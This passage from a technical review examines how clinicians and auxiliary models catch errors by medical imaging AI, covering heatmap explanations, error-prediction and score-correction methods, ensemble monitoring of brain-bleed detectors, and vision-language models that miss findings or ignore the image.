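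In a much larger randomized study, published in *JAMA* in 2023, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues asked 457 clinicians to judge whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease had caused hospital patients' acute respiratory failure. The clinicians saw predictions from a standard model and from deliberately biased models. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, one biased model gave a high likelihood of pneumonia to patients aged 80 or older. Half the clinicians also saw heatmaps. Without AI help, the clinicians were right 73% of the time.

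| Model | Change in accuracy without heatmaps | Change in accuracy with heatmaps |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

Heatmaps improved accuracy with the biased models by 2.3 points (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2), so they may have had no effect or recovered more than half of the lost accuracy, but they didn't recover all of it. The test was favorable to heatmaps because the biased models' heatmaps highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80. In Chapagai and colleagues' data, heatmaps of wrong predictions rarely contained such an obvious clue.

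Later evidence mostly agrees with this result. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians assessed explanations. Explanations increased trust in 24 of the 33 studies that measured it. Only six studies tested safety directly, for example by including cases that the AI got wrong. Explanations helped in two of these, did harm in two, made no difference in one and had mixed effects in one.

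In one of the stronger studies in the review, 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans with an accuracy of 82.5% on their own, 87.7% with AI and 88.5% with AI and heatmaps. The gain from adding heatmaps wasn't statistically significant, and 31% of the changes the surgeons made after seeing an explanation were wrong. In another experiment, with 92 radiologists, even hand-designed heatmaps didn't reduce reliance on incorrect AI advice.

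Some explanations seem to help. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, the average accuracy of 76 dermatologists was 79.9% with AI but no explanations and 82.7% with explanations. Accuracy rose for 34 of them, fell for 20 and stayed the same for 22. This gain doesn't show whether they became better at rejecting wrong advice. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* describes a study that varied whether the advice was correct. Explanations improved the combined rate at which clinicians accepted correct advice and rejected incorrect advice, although the review also lists that study among those with signs of over-reliance or similar biases.

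Ud Din and colleagues found that explanations helped most consistently when they made clinicians compare alternatives. Showing similar past cases raised accuracy from 78.8% to 80.9% in a study with 16 readers. The effect of explanations may also depend on experience. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) summarizes experiments on skin diagnosis in which explanations made lay people more likely to defer to the AI, while experienced physicians were better at resisting its mistakes.

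The margin separates right from wrong predictions better than a heatmap does, but showing clinicians a confidence score can make their diagnoses less accurate. In *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Rezaeian, Bayrak and Asan, 2025), 28 clinicians diagnosed breast ultrasound images with help from a model that was right 81% of the time. High confidence scores increased trust but led clinicians to rely on the model too much, which lowered their accuracy. Low scores made them slower and more cautious. Using confidence to choose which cases get a second reading avoids this overreliance if the second reader doesn't see the score.

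### Finding a flaw in the model and judging a single case

An explanation can help a developer even when it doesn't help with a single patient. In the counterfactual study, the explanations didn't make the radiologists more suspicious of false positives overall, but one radiologist came to believe that the model was using chest tubes to recognize collapsed lungs, which gives a developer something to investigate.

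A reader who rejects every positive call that seems to rest on a chest tube could do harm. Suppose the disease in the invented cohort is a collapsed lung, and the heatmap highlights a chest tube in 40% of the 900 true positives and 20% of the 540 false positives. Of these 468 calls, 360 are correct and 108 (23%) are false, compared with 37.5% of all positive calls. The share is lower because most patients with such a tube have had a collapsed lung. Rejecting all 468 calls would remove 108 false positives but add 360 missed findings.

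The developer would see a tube highlighted in about a third of the heatmaps, and could measure the model's sensitivity separately in patients with and without a tube. A large gap would be a reason to retrain the model with more untreated patients.

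## Predicting errors and reversing the classifier's output

Explanations rely on a reader to notice and overrule a wrong prediction. A hospital could instead train an auxiliary model to predict when the primary model is wrong, then automatically reverse the outputs it flags. This can help only if the auxiliary model uses information that is missing from the primary model's score.

### What the score alone can't correct

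If the primary model is well calibrated, a positive call with a score of p is wrong with probability 1 − p, and a negative call with probability p. With a decision threshold of 0.5, the model always gives the likelier answer, so

chance of error = min(p, 1 − p)

The probability that a call is wrong is never more than one half. A scan that scores 0.53 has a 47% chance of being a false positive. If the hospital reversed the call, the scan would have a 53% chance of being a missed finding. Reversing even the least confident calls therefore can't raise accuracy.

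When the threshold is below 0.5, a positive call can be more likely wrong than right. If the threshold is 0.2, a scan that scores 0.3 counts as positive but has a 70% chance of being healthy. Reversing every positive call with a score below 0.5 would reduce the number of errors, but this is the same as raising the threshold to 0.5. Reversing the uncertain positives in the invented cohort was also equivalent to raising the threshold, and it lowered total errors but tripled the missed findings.

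The total number of errors can be a misleading measure. Chapagai and colleagues' convolutional network made 19,862 positive calls on X-rays from the NIH, of which 35.8% were right. Reversing all of them would remove about 12,750 false positives and add about 7,110 missed findings. The network would make about 5,640 fewer errors, but it would no longer detect any findings.

Reversing predictions can help when a model is poorly calibrated. If its scores are too high, some of its positive calls above 0.5 will be wrong more than half the time, and reversing those calls would correct more errors than it introduces. But as long as disease is still more common at higher scores, this has the same effect as raising the threshold.

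To do better than a new threshold, the auxiliary model could use the patient's age, the clinical notes or the primary network's internal features, but the confidence score may already reflect much of that information. Shin and Kim tested detectors that measure how unusual a photograph's features are. Comparing each photograph only with training photographs of its predicted class, instead of with all of them, raised the error-detection AUROC by 5.6 percentage points when they used the detector alone, but by only about 0.2 points when they combined it with the classifier's confidence.

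### CheXbreak

*CheXbreak* (Chen, Kim and colleagues, 2021) introduced this kind of correction for chest X-rays. The team studied ten high-performing classifiers on 700 X-ray examinations from Stanford, and first looked for patients whom the classifiers tended to misjudge. Age helped to predict errors for some of the classifiers, as did a lung lesion, a collapsed lung or a support device, such as a tube or pacemaker. Age is in the patient's record before anyone reads the X-ray, but a hospital would need a radiologist or another program to identify the other features.

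The team then trained auxiliary models to predict errors from the classifiers' outputs and the patients' clinical features. The best model detected errors with an AUROC of 0.881, compared with 0.751 for the plain margin. The gap is surprisingly large, given that Bernhardt and colleagues found no method that consistently beat plain confidence.

Part of the gap may arise because, when a disease is rare, negative calls are nearly always right and positive calls are often wrong. An auxiliary model given the classifier's output can learn this difference, but the margin doesn't reflect it because it is calculated the same way on both sides of the threshold.

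In the invented cohort, suppose a detector rates every positive call as more doubtful than every negative call and makes no other distinction. Of all pairs of one wrong and one right prediction, 76% consist of a false positive and a true negative, which the detector ranks correctly. Another 22% are ties, which count as half, so the AUROC is 0.87 even though the detector uses only the model's yes or no. If 32% of patients had the disease and the model's sensitivity and specificity were unchanged, the detector's AUROC would be only about 0.62.

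CheXbreak's results fit this pattern. Its AUROCs were highest for consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid or other material), followed by edema, fluid around the lungs, enlarged hearts and atelectasis (collapsed areas of lung). This is also their order from rarest to most common in Chapagai and colleagues' Stanford X-rays, where 61 of 720 showed consolidation and 233 showed atelectasis. Five conditions are too few to prove the explanation, but the match is a reason to measure error detection separately for positive and negative calls.

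### When to reverse a prediction

CheXbreak's correction reverses predictions that its auxiliary model rates as very likely to be wrong. Let e be the estimated chance that a prediction is wrong. To reduce the total number of errors, a hospital should reverse a prediction only if e is above 0.5.

The auxiliary model only has to put each case on the correct side of the cut-off, so its estimate of e can be imprecise. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) makes a similar point about Chow's rule for referring doubtful cases. If the rule classifies every case with a probability above 0.8 as positive, a probability of 0.88 leads to the same decision as 0.96.

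The CheXbreak team measured the effect of its correction with the F1 score, which leaves out true negatives:

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

TP is the number of true positives, FP the number of false positives and FN the number of missed findings. The denominator equals the number of positive calls plus the number of diseased patients. Reversing one positive call lowers the denominator by 1 and removes 1 − e true positives on average, so F1 rises only if

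e > 1 − F1 / 2

Reversing a negative call raises the denominator by 1 and adds e true positives on average, so F1 rises if

e > F1 / 2

The invented model has an F1 of 1,800 / 2,440, or 0.738. To raise it, the hospital should reverse positive calls that have more than a 63% chance of being wrong and negative calls that have more than a 37% chance. Reversing the 500 uncertain positives, of which 60% are wrong, would lower F1 to 0.722 even though total errors would fall. Reversing a negative call with a 40% chance of being wrong would raise F1 but increase the expected number of errors.

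CheXbreak's correction raised F1 only slightly, by 0.008 for consolidation and 0.003 for edema. In the invented cohort, a gain of 0.008 would mean 26 fewer false positives out of 540 if the number of missed findings stayed the same. But 60 fewer false positives and 20 more missed findings would produce the same gain, so a hospital can't tell from the F1 results whether more patients with the disease would go undetected.

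### How a good error detector can worsen diagnosis

The detector's AUROC is 0.881. If its scores for right and wrong predictions follow bell curves of equal width, it could flag 65% of the wrong predictions while also flagging 10% of the right ones. Suppose these rates hold for both positive and negative calls in the invented cohort.

| Which flagged calls the hospital reverses | False positives | Missed findings | Total errors |
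|---|---|---|---|
| None | 540 | 100 | 640 |
| Positive calls | 189 | 190 | 379 |
| Negative calls | 1,386 | 35 | 1,421 |
| Both | 1,035 | 125 | 1,160 |

Reversing every flagged call would nearly double the number of errors, because the detector wrongly flags 846 of the 8,460 correct negatives. Reversing the flagged negatives would recover only 65 missed findings.

In general, if the detector flags a share d of the wrong calls and a share f of the right ones, reversing the flagged calls reduces errors only if

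d / f > number of right calls / number of wrong calls

For the invented model, the right side is 1.7 for positive calls and 85 for negative ones. The detector's ratio is 6.5, so reversing the calls it flags reduces errors among positive calls but not among negative ones. Even if only positive calls are reversed, missed findings rise from 100 to 190, because 10% of the 900 true positives are changed to negative.

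A realistic detector may also do much worse on positive calls alone, where Chapagai and colleagues' margins had AUROCs of 0.61 to 0.69. A detector with an AUROC of 0.65 that still flagged 10% of the right calls would catch only about 23% of the false positives. Reversing the flagged calls would remove 125 false positives and add 90 missed findings.

### A later test on skin lesions and prostate tissue

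No team seems to have repeated CheXbreak's correction on other chest X-rays, but Mohammadi-Seif and Baeza-Yates (2026), in *Improving Model Safety by Targeted Error Correction*, tested a similar method on two other kinds of medical image. Their primary model sorts skin lesions into seven types, four benign and three malignant. One auxiliary model uses the primary model's seven probabilities to predict whether the classification is wrong. If it flags an error, a second auxiliary model predicts whether the primary model has mistaken a benign lesion for a malignant one or the reverse. If so, the system switches to the most probable type in the other category.

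They also tested the method on prostate tissue, which the primary model classifies as healthy or as one of three grades of cancer. In the table, a false positive is a benign case called malignant, and a missed finding is a malignant case called benign.

| Test | False positives before | After | Missed findings before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skin lesions (1,512 images) | 153 | 75 | 67 | 70 |
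| Prostate tissue (2,122 images) | 55 | 52 | 136 | 115 |

Mohammadi-Seif and Baeza-Yates report a 34.1% reduction in dangerous errors on skin lesions. The entire reduction came from fewer false positives, while three more cancers went undetected. The change may still be worthwhile, since it spares 78 patients a false alarm, but a dermatologist would be unlikely to call it a reduction in the most dangerous errors. The prostate result is better, with fewer errors of both kinds.

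These gains came from weak error detectors. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, the first auxiliary model scored 0.42 for skin lesions and 0.09 for prostate tissue. The scores may be low because Mohammadi-Seif and Baeza-Yates trained the auxiliary model on the primary model's outputs for images the primary model had already been trained on. A network tends to be more accurate and more confident on its training images than on new ones.

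The system uses only the primary model's outputs, but its success is consistent with the limit on correcting from the score alone. The primary model picks the most probable of seven types, which can be malignant even when the lesion is probably benign, or the reverse. If a lesion has a probability of 0.4 for melanoma and 0.3 for each of two benign types, the model predicts melanoma, although the lesion has a 60% chance of being benign. Comparing the total probability of the benign types with that of the malignant types would correct this without an auxiliary model.

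Training the same kind of network only to separate benign from malignant lesions also achieves most of the gain. On that task, the original model was right 85.5% of the time, the network trained only for it 89.4%, and the corrected system 90.4%. The two auxiliary models therefore improved on the simpler classifier by only about one percentage point, or roughly 15 of the 1,512 images.

### Adjusting scores instead of reversing them

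A hospital can also correct the scores of a whole group of patients by as much as the evidence supports. Kim, Ghorbani and Zou (2018), in *Multiaccuracy*, developed a method that needs only the primary model's scores and a fairly small set of labeled cases. An auxiliary model, which they call the auditor, looks for a pattern h in the patients' data that predicts the gap between the score f and the true answer y (1 for disease, 0 for none). The method keeps correcting until the auditor can find no pattern for which

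average of h × (f − y) > α

where α is the amount of bias the hospital will tolerate.

Suppose 20% of patients have a chest drain, their average score is 0.5, and only 30% of them have the disease. If h is 1 for patients with a drain and 0 for everyone else, the average of h × (score − outcome) across all patients is 0.2 × (0.5 − 0.3), or 0.04. If α is 0.01, this average is above the limit, so the method lowers the scores of patients with drains and then searches again, ideally using new labeled cases to avoid fitting chance patterns in the old ones. Patients with drains who score very high can stay positive, whereas reversing every positive call in the group would make those patients negative too.

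The auditor searches all the cases together, and also the positive and negative calls separately, because false positives and missed findings may have different causes. Under the method's "do no harm" guarantee, if the primary model already makes few errors in a group that the auditor can identify, the correction can't greatly increase that group's error rate. But the guarantee covers all errors combined, so the correction could still replace some false positives with missed findings.

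Kim and colleagues improved accuracy for disadvantaged groups in three applications, including a partly simulated diagnosis task. Their method can use information that the score lacks, an advantage over any rule based on the margin. It still needs labeled cases that represent the hospital's patients, including enough from the groups in which the model fails.

### Replacing the answer on uncertain cases

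Another option is to replace the primary model's answer on uncertain scans with an auxiliary model's answer. The auxiliary model might be a separately trained image classifier or a program that reads clinical notes.

Of the 800 uncertain scans in the invented cohort, 250 come from patients with the disease and 550 from patients without it. On these scans, the primary model finds 200 of the 250 diseased patients (a sensitivity of 80%) and correctly calls 250 of the 550 healthy ones negative (a specificity of 45%). The table shows the errors in the whole cohort for different ways of replacing the primary model's answers on these 800 scans.

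| Answer used for the uncertain scans | False positives | Missed findings | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primary model | 540 | 100 | 640 |
| Auxiliary model, 80% sensitivity and 80% specificity | 350 | 100 | 450 |
| Auxiliary model, 60% sensitivity and 80% specificity | 350 | 150 | 500 |
| "Negative" for every scan | 240 | 300 | 540 |

The first auxiliary model removes 190 false positives without adding missed findings. The second also reduces total errors, but it gives a negative result to 50% more sick patients. Even a program that labels every scan negative reduces total errors by 100. Because the primary model's specificity is so low on these scans, almost any auxiliary model that rarely labels scans positive will seem to help.

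Each kind of error has its own condition. If the replaced cases include D diseased and H healthy patients, then

change in missed findings = D × (primary sensitivity − auxiliary sensitivity)

change in false positives = H × (primary specificity − auxiliary specificity)

with all four rates measured on the replaced cases. Missed findings fall only if the auxiliary model has the higher sensitivity there, and false positives fall only if it has the higher specificity. Total errors fall if the two changes add up to less than zero.

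When an auxiliary model reduces one kind of error but increases the other, whether to use it depends on how much harm each error does. The second auxiliary model removes 190 false positives and adds 50 missed findings, so it is worthwhile only if a missed finding does less than 3.8 times as much harm as a false positive. With the earlier penalties of 30 for a miss and 10 for a false positive, the model would lower the hospital's total penalty, but it would raise the total if the penalty for a miss were 100.

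A vendor's published sensitivity can't show whether missed findings would rise or fall, because it covers easy scans as well as hard ones. The hospital needs the auxiliary model's results on its own uncertain cases, and uncertain cases with the disease are scarce. In the invented cohort, finding 50 of them would take 2,000 scans. If the auxiliary model detected 40 of those 50, its sensitivity would be 80%, with a 95% confidence interval from 67% to 89%. With an interval that wide, the hospital still couldn't tell whether it would miss more findings or fewer.

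### Predicting disagreement with the radiologist

Error predictors need labeled errors to learn from, and these are hard to collect. Hospitals have many more cases in which a radiologist's report simply differs from the classifier's output. *AI-clinician collaboration via disagreement prediction* (Sanchez, Alford et al., 2023) proposes predicting these disagreements and using the predictions to decide what to show the radiologist.

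One study tested DrAid, a chest X-ray tool used at a Vietnamese hospital, on 9,775 patients. The paper reports that DrAid and radiologists disagreed at an average rate of 6.5% across findings, with a median of 2.6%, though its table gives 5.3% and 2.4%. The rate was 1.2% for collapsed lungs and 26.6% for the conclusion that an X-ray showed nothing abnormal. One radiologist labeled more than 99% of the cases, and there was no independent reference standard, so these figures mostly measure how often DrAid differed from one person.

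The proposed system leaves the decision to the radiologist, even when it predicts disagreement. If the finding is serious, the radiologist must answer yes or no before submitting the report. Less serious findings go on a list for a quick look. When the system predicts agreement, it automatically adds the classifier's positive findings to the report, where the radiologist can remove them, and leaves out the negative ones. It can also request a second opinion if the radiologist rejects an apparently reliable prediction about a serious finding.

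Sanchez and colleagues estimated that this would reduce radiologists' work by 4.8%. They simulated a model that predicts disagreement, instead of training one, by randomly flagging 80% of the real disagreements and 3% of the agreements. They also assumed that 5% of disagreements on serious findings get a second opinion, and that each action takes a fixed amount of work. For example, they assumed that searching for a finding takes four times as much work as clicking a button.

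The result depends heavily on the predictor flagging 3% of the agreements. At 1%, work would fall by about 9.6%, and at 10%, it would rise by 12%. Catching more of the real disagreements also adds a little work.

The simulation assumes a very good predictor, one that flags 80% of disagreements and only 3% of agreements. If the scores for disagreements and agreements followed bell curves of equal width, this would require an AUROC of about 0.97. With CheXbreak's AUROC of 0.881, flagging 80% of disagreements would mean also flagging about 20% of agreements, well into the range where the system adds work. The comparison is rough because predicting disagreement isn't the same task as predicting error, but the simulation doesn't show that 0.97 is achievable.

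Sharma, Long and colleagues (2026), in *CheXthought*, trained a model to predict disagreement from a chest X-ray. It predicted that AI systems and radiologists would disagree 35.1% of the time on average, close to the observed 32.3%. The predicted rates were within 5 percentage points of the observed ones for six of nine categories of finding. However, a program that gave every X-ray the same average rate could also match the overall figure, and it would be useless for choosing which X-rays to review. To use the model for that, a hospital would need to know how well it ranks individual X-rays by their likelihood of disagreement.

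Evidence on ranking is less encouraging than the simulation. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026) reports an attempt to predict when physicians would disagree in judging AI answers to health questions. The best predictor, which used features such as answer length, had an AUROC of only 0.58. The paper contrasts this with 0.78 in earlier work on grading eye disease from photographs, a more standardized task that is closer to reading X-rays.

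Disagreement also depends on who reads the scan. In the 2026 study *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, radiologists disagreed with an AI tool for detecting blood clots in the lungs on 3.3% of weekday scans and 3.4% of weekend scans. Male radiologists overrode 18.0% of the tool's positive results, and female radiologists overrode 11.6% (p = 0.037). A program trained on these disagreements could learn the habits of particular radiologists along with the tool's mistakes.

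Reversing an output because a radiologist would probably disagree with it assumes that the radiologist would be right. In Sharma and colleagues' data, radiologists disagreed with one another 31.8% of the time, almost as often as they disagreed with AI systems. On many of those X-rays, correctly predicting a disagreement would still not show which answer was wrong.

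## Second opinions from other image models

A hospital can run a second image model on the same scan and compare its answer with the primary model's, instead of predicting where a radiologist would disagree with the primary model. This requires only the primary model's yes or no, so it works with products that don't show their confidence scores. The second model can reveal an error only if it gets that scan right, so the benefit depends on the two models failing on different scans.

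Suppose a second model reads the 10,000 scans of the invented cohort with the same sensitivity (90%) and specificity (94%) as the primary model.

| Errors the two models share | Missed findings caught (of 100) | False positives caught (of 540) | Correct calls disputed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only those expected by chance | 90 | 508 | 598 |
| 60% | 40 | 216 | 256 |
| All | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the first two rows, half of the disagreements are errors by the primary model, because two equally accurate models are each right in half of their disagreements. When the models share errors, they disagree less often and the errors they both make go unreviewed, but each review is still as likely to find an error by the primary model.

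### Stanford's Ensembled Monitoring Model

Fang and colleagues, at Stanford, built the Ensembled Monitoring Model to check brain-bleed detectors without access to their internal workings. It consists of five neural networks with different architectures, each trained separately on the same 18,370 head scans from a 2019 public competition. Each network classifies a scan as showing a bleed or not. The *agreement* is the percentage of the five networks that give the same answer as the primary model, the detector being checked. It can be 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100%.

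The radiologist can use the level of agreement between the models to decide whether to trust the primary model's answer more than usual, about as much as usual, or less. The cut-offs differ for positive and negative calls.

| Primary model's call | Trust it less | About the same | Trust it more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bleed | 0% to 40% | 60% or 80% | 100% |
| No bleed | 0% | 20% to 80% | 100% |

A positive call gets a flag if at least three of the five networks disagree with it, but a negative call gets one only if all five do. The team chose these cut-offs with advice from radiologists, after looking at how accurate the primary model was at each level of agreement. They don't mention using a separate set of scans to choose the cut-offs, so the reported gains may be somewhat too high.

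They tested the system on 2,919 head CT scans from Stanford, 1,315 of them with a bleed, and used it to check two primary models. One was an FDA-cleared commercial product, which they don't name, and the other was the open-source program that came second in the 2019 competition. They retrained that program on half of the competition scans and trained the five networks on the other half, so that the program and the networks wouldn't learn from the same examples. Results were similar for both primary models, and the figures below are for the commercial one.

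The counts in the preprint imply that the product missed 532 of the 1,315 bleeds and raised 60 false positives among the 1,604 other scans. Its specificity was 96.3%, but its sensitivity was only 59.5%, compared with 81.5% for the detector that Chavoshi and colleagues studied. This low sensitivity left more bleeds for a second reader to find than a better primary model would have.

### Gains and unnecessary flags at three prevalences

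Nearly half of the test scans showed a bleed, far more than in ordinary practice, so the team resampled them to prevalences of 30%, 15% and 5%. They measured the gain as the percentage increase in the share of correct calls, assuming that radiologists correct every error the system flags. In this table, the relative gains and the percentages of unnecessary flags come from the preprint. The other columns are calculated from these figures and the counts above.

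| Prevalence and type of call | Relative gain in accuracy | Unnecessary flags | Errors flagged per 10,000 scans | Unnecessary flags per 10,000 scans | Reviews per error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30%, positive | 4.7% | 0.89% | 84 of 262 | 89 | 2.1 |
| 15%, positive | 11% | 0.45% | 98 of 318 | 45 | 1.5 |
| 5%, positive | 38% | 0.14% | 113 of 355 | 14 | 1.1 |
| 30%, negative | 3.4% | 1.1% | 229 of 1,214 | 110 | 1.5 |
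| 15%, negative | 1.4% | 1.3% | 115 of 607 | 130 | 2.1 |
| 5%, negative | 0.41% | 1.4% | 38 of 202 | 140 | 4.7 |

Flags improve the product's positive calls most when bleeds are rare. At a prevalence of 5%, only 46% of its positive calls are right. If radiologists corrected the 113 flagged false positives, 63% of the scans it called positive would end up with the right answer, a relative gain of 38%. Almost all the positive calls flagged at this prevalence are wrong. But about two-thirds of the false positives get no flag at each of the three prevalences.

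For negative calls, Fang and colleagues conclude that the gain outweighs the unnecessary flags only at a prevalence of 30%. At 15% the two are about equal, and at 5% the flags outweigh the gain by more than three to one.

That comparison weights an unnecessary flag and a missed bleed equally. At 5%, a radiologist would re-read fewer than five scans to find each missed bleed, compared with six for the uncertain negatives in the invented cohort. With the earlier penalties of 30 for a miss and 3 for a review, the 178 reviews would add 534 in penalties and avoid about 1,140. Checking negative calls would then be worthwhile even at the lowest prevalence, though about 164 of the 202 missed bleeds would remain unflagged.

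The gains are also measured against the detector working alone. A radiologist reads every head scan and would find some of the bleeds the detector missed without a flag, so the benefit to patients is probably smaller than the gains in the table.

Stanford Medicine's *New AI Monitoring Method Helps Convey When to Trust AI Predictions* summarizes the version that *npj Digital Medicine* published in October 2025. Its main figures match those of the May preprint, including the gain of up to 38% and the rate of unnecessary flags below 1%. According to the summary, checking negative calls was worthwhile at a prevalence typical of emergency departments. But in the preprint's Stanford data, 34.8% of in-patient scans showed a bleed, compared with 9.1% of out-patient and 6.5% of emergency scans. By those figures, the emergency department's prevalence is close to the level at which the team thought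 checking negative calls wasn't worthwhile. A hospital should measure the prevalence in each department before using the method.

### Errors that all five networks share

The table shows how often all five networks agreed with the commercial product on the original 2,919 scans.

| Product's call | All five agreed | At least one disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Correct positive | 632 | 151 |
| False positive | 21 | 39 |
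| Correct negative | 847 | 697 |
| Missed bleed | 117 | 415 |

On 138 scans, the product was wrong and all five networks agreed with it. These scans make up about 5% of cases (the preprint reports 4%) but contain 23% of the product's 592 errors. The radiologist would see the system's highest confidence rating on each of them.

So many shared errors can't be a coincidence. If each network had independently made the same mistake on half of the 592 scans that the product got wrong, all five would have done so on about 18. For all five to share 138 errors by chance, each network would have to be wrong on about 75% of those scans.

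Most of the 138 scans showed either an extremely subtle bleed or something that closely resembled one. In a separate analysis of 281 scans with detailed annotations, bleed volume most influenced whether the networks agreed about a positive scan. In the policy brief *Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI*, Fang, Cheuy and colleagues (2026) note that such scans are hard for radiologists too. They also report that the system performed differently across gender, age and racial groups, probably because the training scans didn't represent every group well.

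A negative call is less likely to be a missed bleed when all the networks agree with it. At a prevalence of 5%, about 0.9% of such calls would be missed bleeds, compared with 2.2% of all negative calls. The hospital could also review every negative call on which at least one network disagreed. These calls would include about 158 of the 202 missed bleeds in 10,000 scans, but finding each one would take about 27 reviews, compared with fewer than five under the strict cut-off.

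Error detection improved as the team increased the number of networks from one to four, but adding a fifth made little difference on one of their two measures. More training scans helped up to about 10,000. At a bleed prevalence of 5%, though, small networks trained on only 918 scans did best. The team suspects that the large networks had adapted too closely to the training set, in which 41% of the scans showed a bleed.

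### Comparing two commercial products

A hospital that lacks the labeled scans to train five networks could run a second vendor's product and have radiologists settle the disagreements. Aidoc summarizes one such comparison, between its own brain-bleed detector and Viz.ai's. An academic medical center ran both on 1,192 consecutive head CT scans in June and July 2023, excluding follow-up scans. The products disagreed on 87 scans, and radiologists found a bleed on 43 of those.

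| Measure | Aidoc | Viz.ai |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 99.2% | 68.7% |
| Specificity | 96.8% | 99.6% |
| Positive predictive value | 79.6% | 95.7% |
| Negative predictive value | 99.9% | 96.2% |

What the hospital gains depends on which product it already uses. With 147 bleeds in total, these rates imply that Viz.ai's detector missed about 46 and Aidoc's about 1, while Aidoc's raised about 33 false positives and Viz.ai's about 4. A hospital with Viz.ai's detector could recover nearly all of its missed bleeds by reviewing the 87 disagreements. A hospital with Aidoc's would recover about one, but it could remove most of its false positives. (The implied counts don't quite match the 43 bleeds and 44 other scans among the disagreements. Aidoc's product also failed to process 10 scans that the other one analyzed, which may explain part of the difference.)

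The vendor whose product did better wrote the summary. Radiologists adjudicated only the cases where the two products disagreed, so any bleed that both missed would go uncounted. This partial verification bias could make both products look more sensitive than they are. Fang and colleagues' results suggest that such shared misses aren't rare.

### Vision-language models that miss a collapsed lung

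A *vision-language model* answers written questions about an image. It can check for many findings without further training, unlike a detector for a single condition. It might also make different mistakes than the classifier, because it learned from different data. But a model with a good average score across findings may still do poorly on the one the hospital cares about.

Kale and Bajwa (2026), in *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision–Language Models*, tested five open models: MedGemma-4B, Lingshu-7B, HuatuoGPT-Vision-7B, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and MedVLM-R1. They asked 6,048 yes-or-no questions about seven findings on chest X-rays, with 432 positive and 432 negative cases for each finding. They left MedVLM-R1 out of the detailed comparison because it answered "no" to nearly every question.

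The table shows the results for pneumothorax. The AUROC here measures how well a model's score for "yes" separates X-rays with a collapsed lung from those without one.

| Model | Sensitivity | AUROC of the score |
|---|---|---|
| Lingshu-7B | 67.1% | 0.841 |
| MedGemma-4B | 37.7% | 0.795 |
| HuatuoGPT-Vision-7B | 0% | 0.641 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0% | 0.586 |

HuatuoGPT-Vision and Qwen2.5-VL answered "no" to all 864 questions about pneumothorax (collapsed lung). They gave fluent explanations, which often named a sign of the condition and then described it as absent. Their scores still separated the positive and negative cases slightly better than chance. Kale and Bajwa infer that the models contain some information about the condition but that the threshold for "yes" is too high.

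A lower threshold wouldn't help much, however. If the scores follow bell curves of equal width, a threshold that wrongly flagged 10% of the healthy X-rays would find about 17% of the collapsed lungs with Qwen2.5-VL and 22% with HuatuoGPT-Vision. Even that weak signal may come partly from chest drains, which were visible in many of the positive X-rays. When Kale and Bajwa trained a simple classifier on each model's internal activity, the classifier's AUROC on positives without a visible drain fell below 0.5 for both models. On a second collection, in which radiologists had outlined each collapsed lung, the AUROC was 0.716 for Qwen2.5-VL and 0.746 for HuatuoGPT-Vision. The outlines make the labels more reliable, but they don't rule out drains as a clue, because a patient with a collapsed lung can also have a drain.

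The failure wasn't due to image size or the wording of the question. Qwen2.5-VL still found none of the collapsed lungs with four different prompts, or in a sample of 100 at full resolution. On the collection with outlines, both models missed all 432 cases, including the 144 largest. A version of Qwen2.5-VL ten times the size found 19 of the 432 cases in the original set. A larger MedGemma did better, raising sensitivity from 37.7% to 56.5%.

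If Qwen2.5-VL were the second reader for collapsed lungs, its answers would match the classifier's on every missed finding and contradict every positive call, right or wrong. MedGemma-4B had the opposite bias on atelectasis. It found 94.7% of cases but also reported the condition on 68% of the X-rays without it. At that rate, it would contradict nearly 5,800 of the 8,460 correct negatives in the invented cohort.

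### Answers that don't depend on the image

A vision-language model can also get an answer right without using the scan. In *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (June 2026), Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues asked eight open systems 2,548 yes-or-no questions about chest X-rays. Five were vision-language models: Gemma-4-26B, Qwen3-VL-32B, Mistral-Small-4-119B, MedGemma-1.5-4B and LLaVA-Med-7B. Two were language models, MedGemma-27B-text and DeepSeek-R1-7B, which received only the question. The last was a simple classifier that used image features from RAD-DINO and no text.

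MedGemma-27B-text answered 55.3% of the questions correctly without an image. LLaVA-Med and Mistral were given the images and answered 47.9% and 46.6% correctly. On a subset of questions in which every finding was present, MedGemma answered 91.8% correctly because it usually answered "yes". LLaVA-Med answered "yes" to every question.

The team tested which systems used the image by keeping the question the same and swapping in another patient's X-ray. A system that reads the new X-ray perfectly should change every answer it had got right if the correct answer is now the opposite, and none of them if the correct answer is the same.

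| System | Changed when the correct answer changed | Changed when it stayed the same |
|---|---|---|
| RAD-DINO classifier | 59.5% | 17.7% |
| Gemma-4-26B | 53.6% | 22.3% |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 53.5% | 23.9% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 48.4% | 25.7% |
| Mistral-Small-4-119B | 15.0% | 13.6% |
| LLaVA-Med-7B | 0% | 0% |

The first four systems use the image, but they keep about half of their initially correct answers when those answers become wrong. Mistral changed its answers about as often in both tests, so its changes had little to do with the finding. A hospital could use a few hundred of its own labeled X-rays to run the same test on a candidate second reader.

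Confidence was a poor guide to these failures. For the systems that reported it, average confidence on wrong answers ranged from 81% to 98%. Confidence was, if anything, lower on correct answers that depended on the region a radiologist had marked as the evidence than on other correct answers.

Two radiologists also read a balanced set of 200 of the X-rays. They were right 86% and 82% of the time, compared with 50% to 73% for the eight systems. The four systems that used the image reported the finding on 40% to 49% of the X-rays that didn't have it. At a 40% false-positive rate, a second reader would dispute about 3,380 correct negatives in the invented cohort, and a radiologist would have to review at least 36 cases for each missed finding.

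### Mistakes that vision-language models have in common

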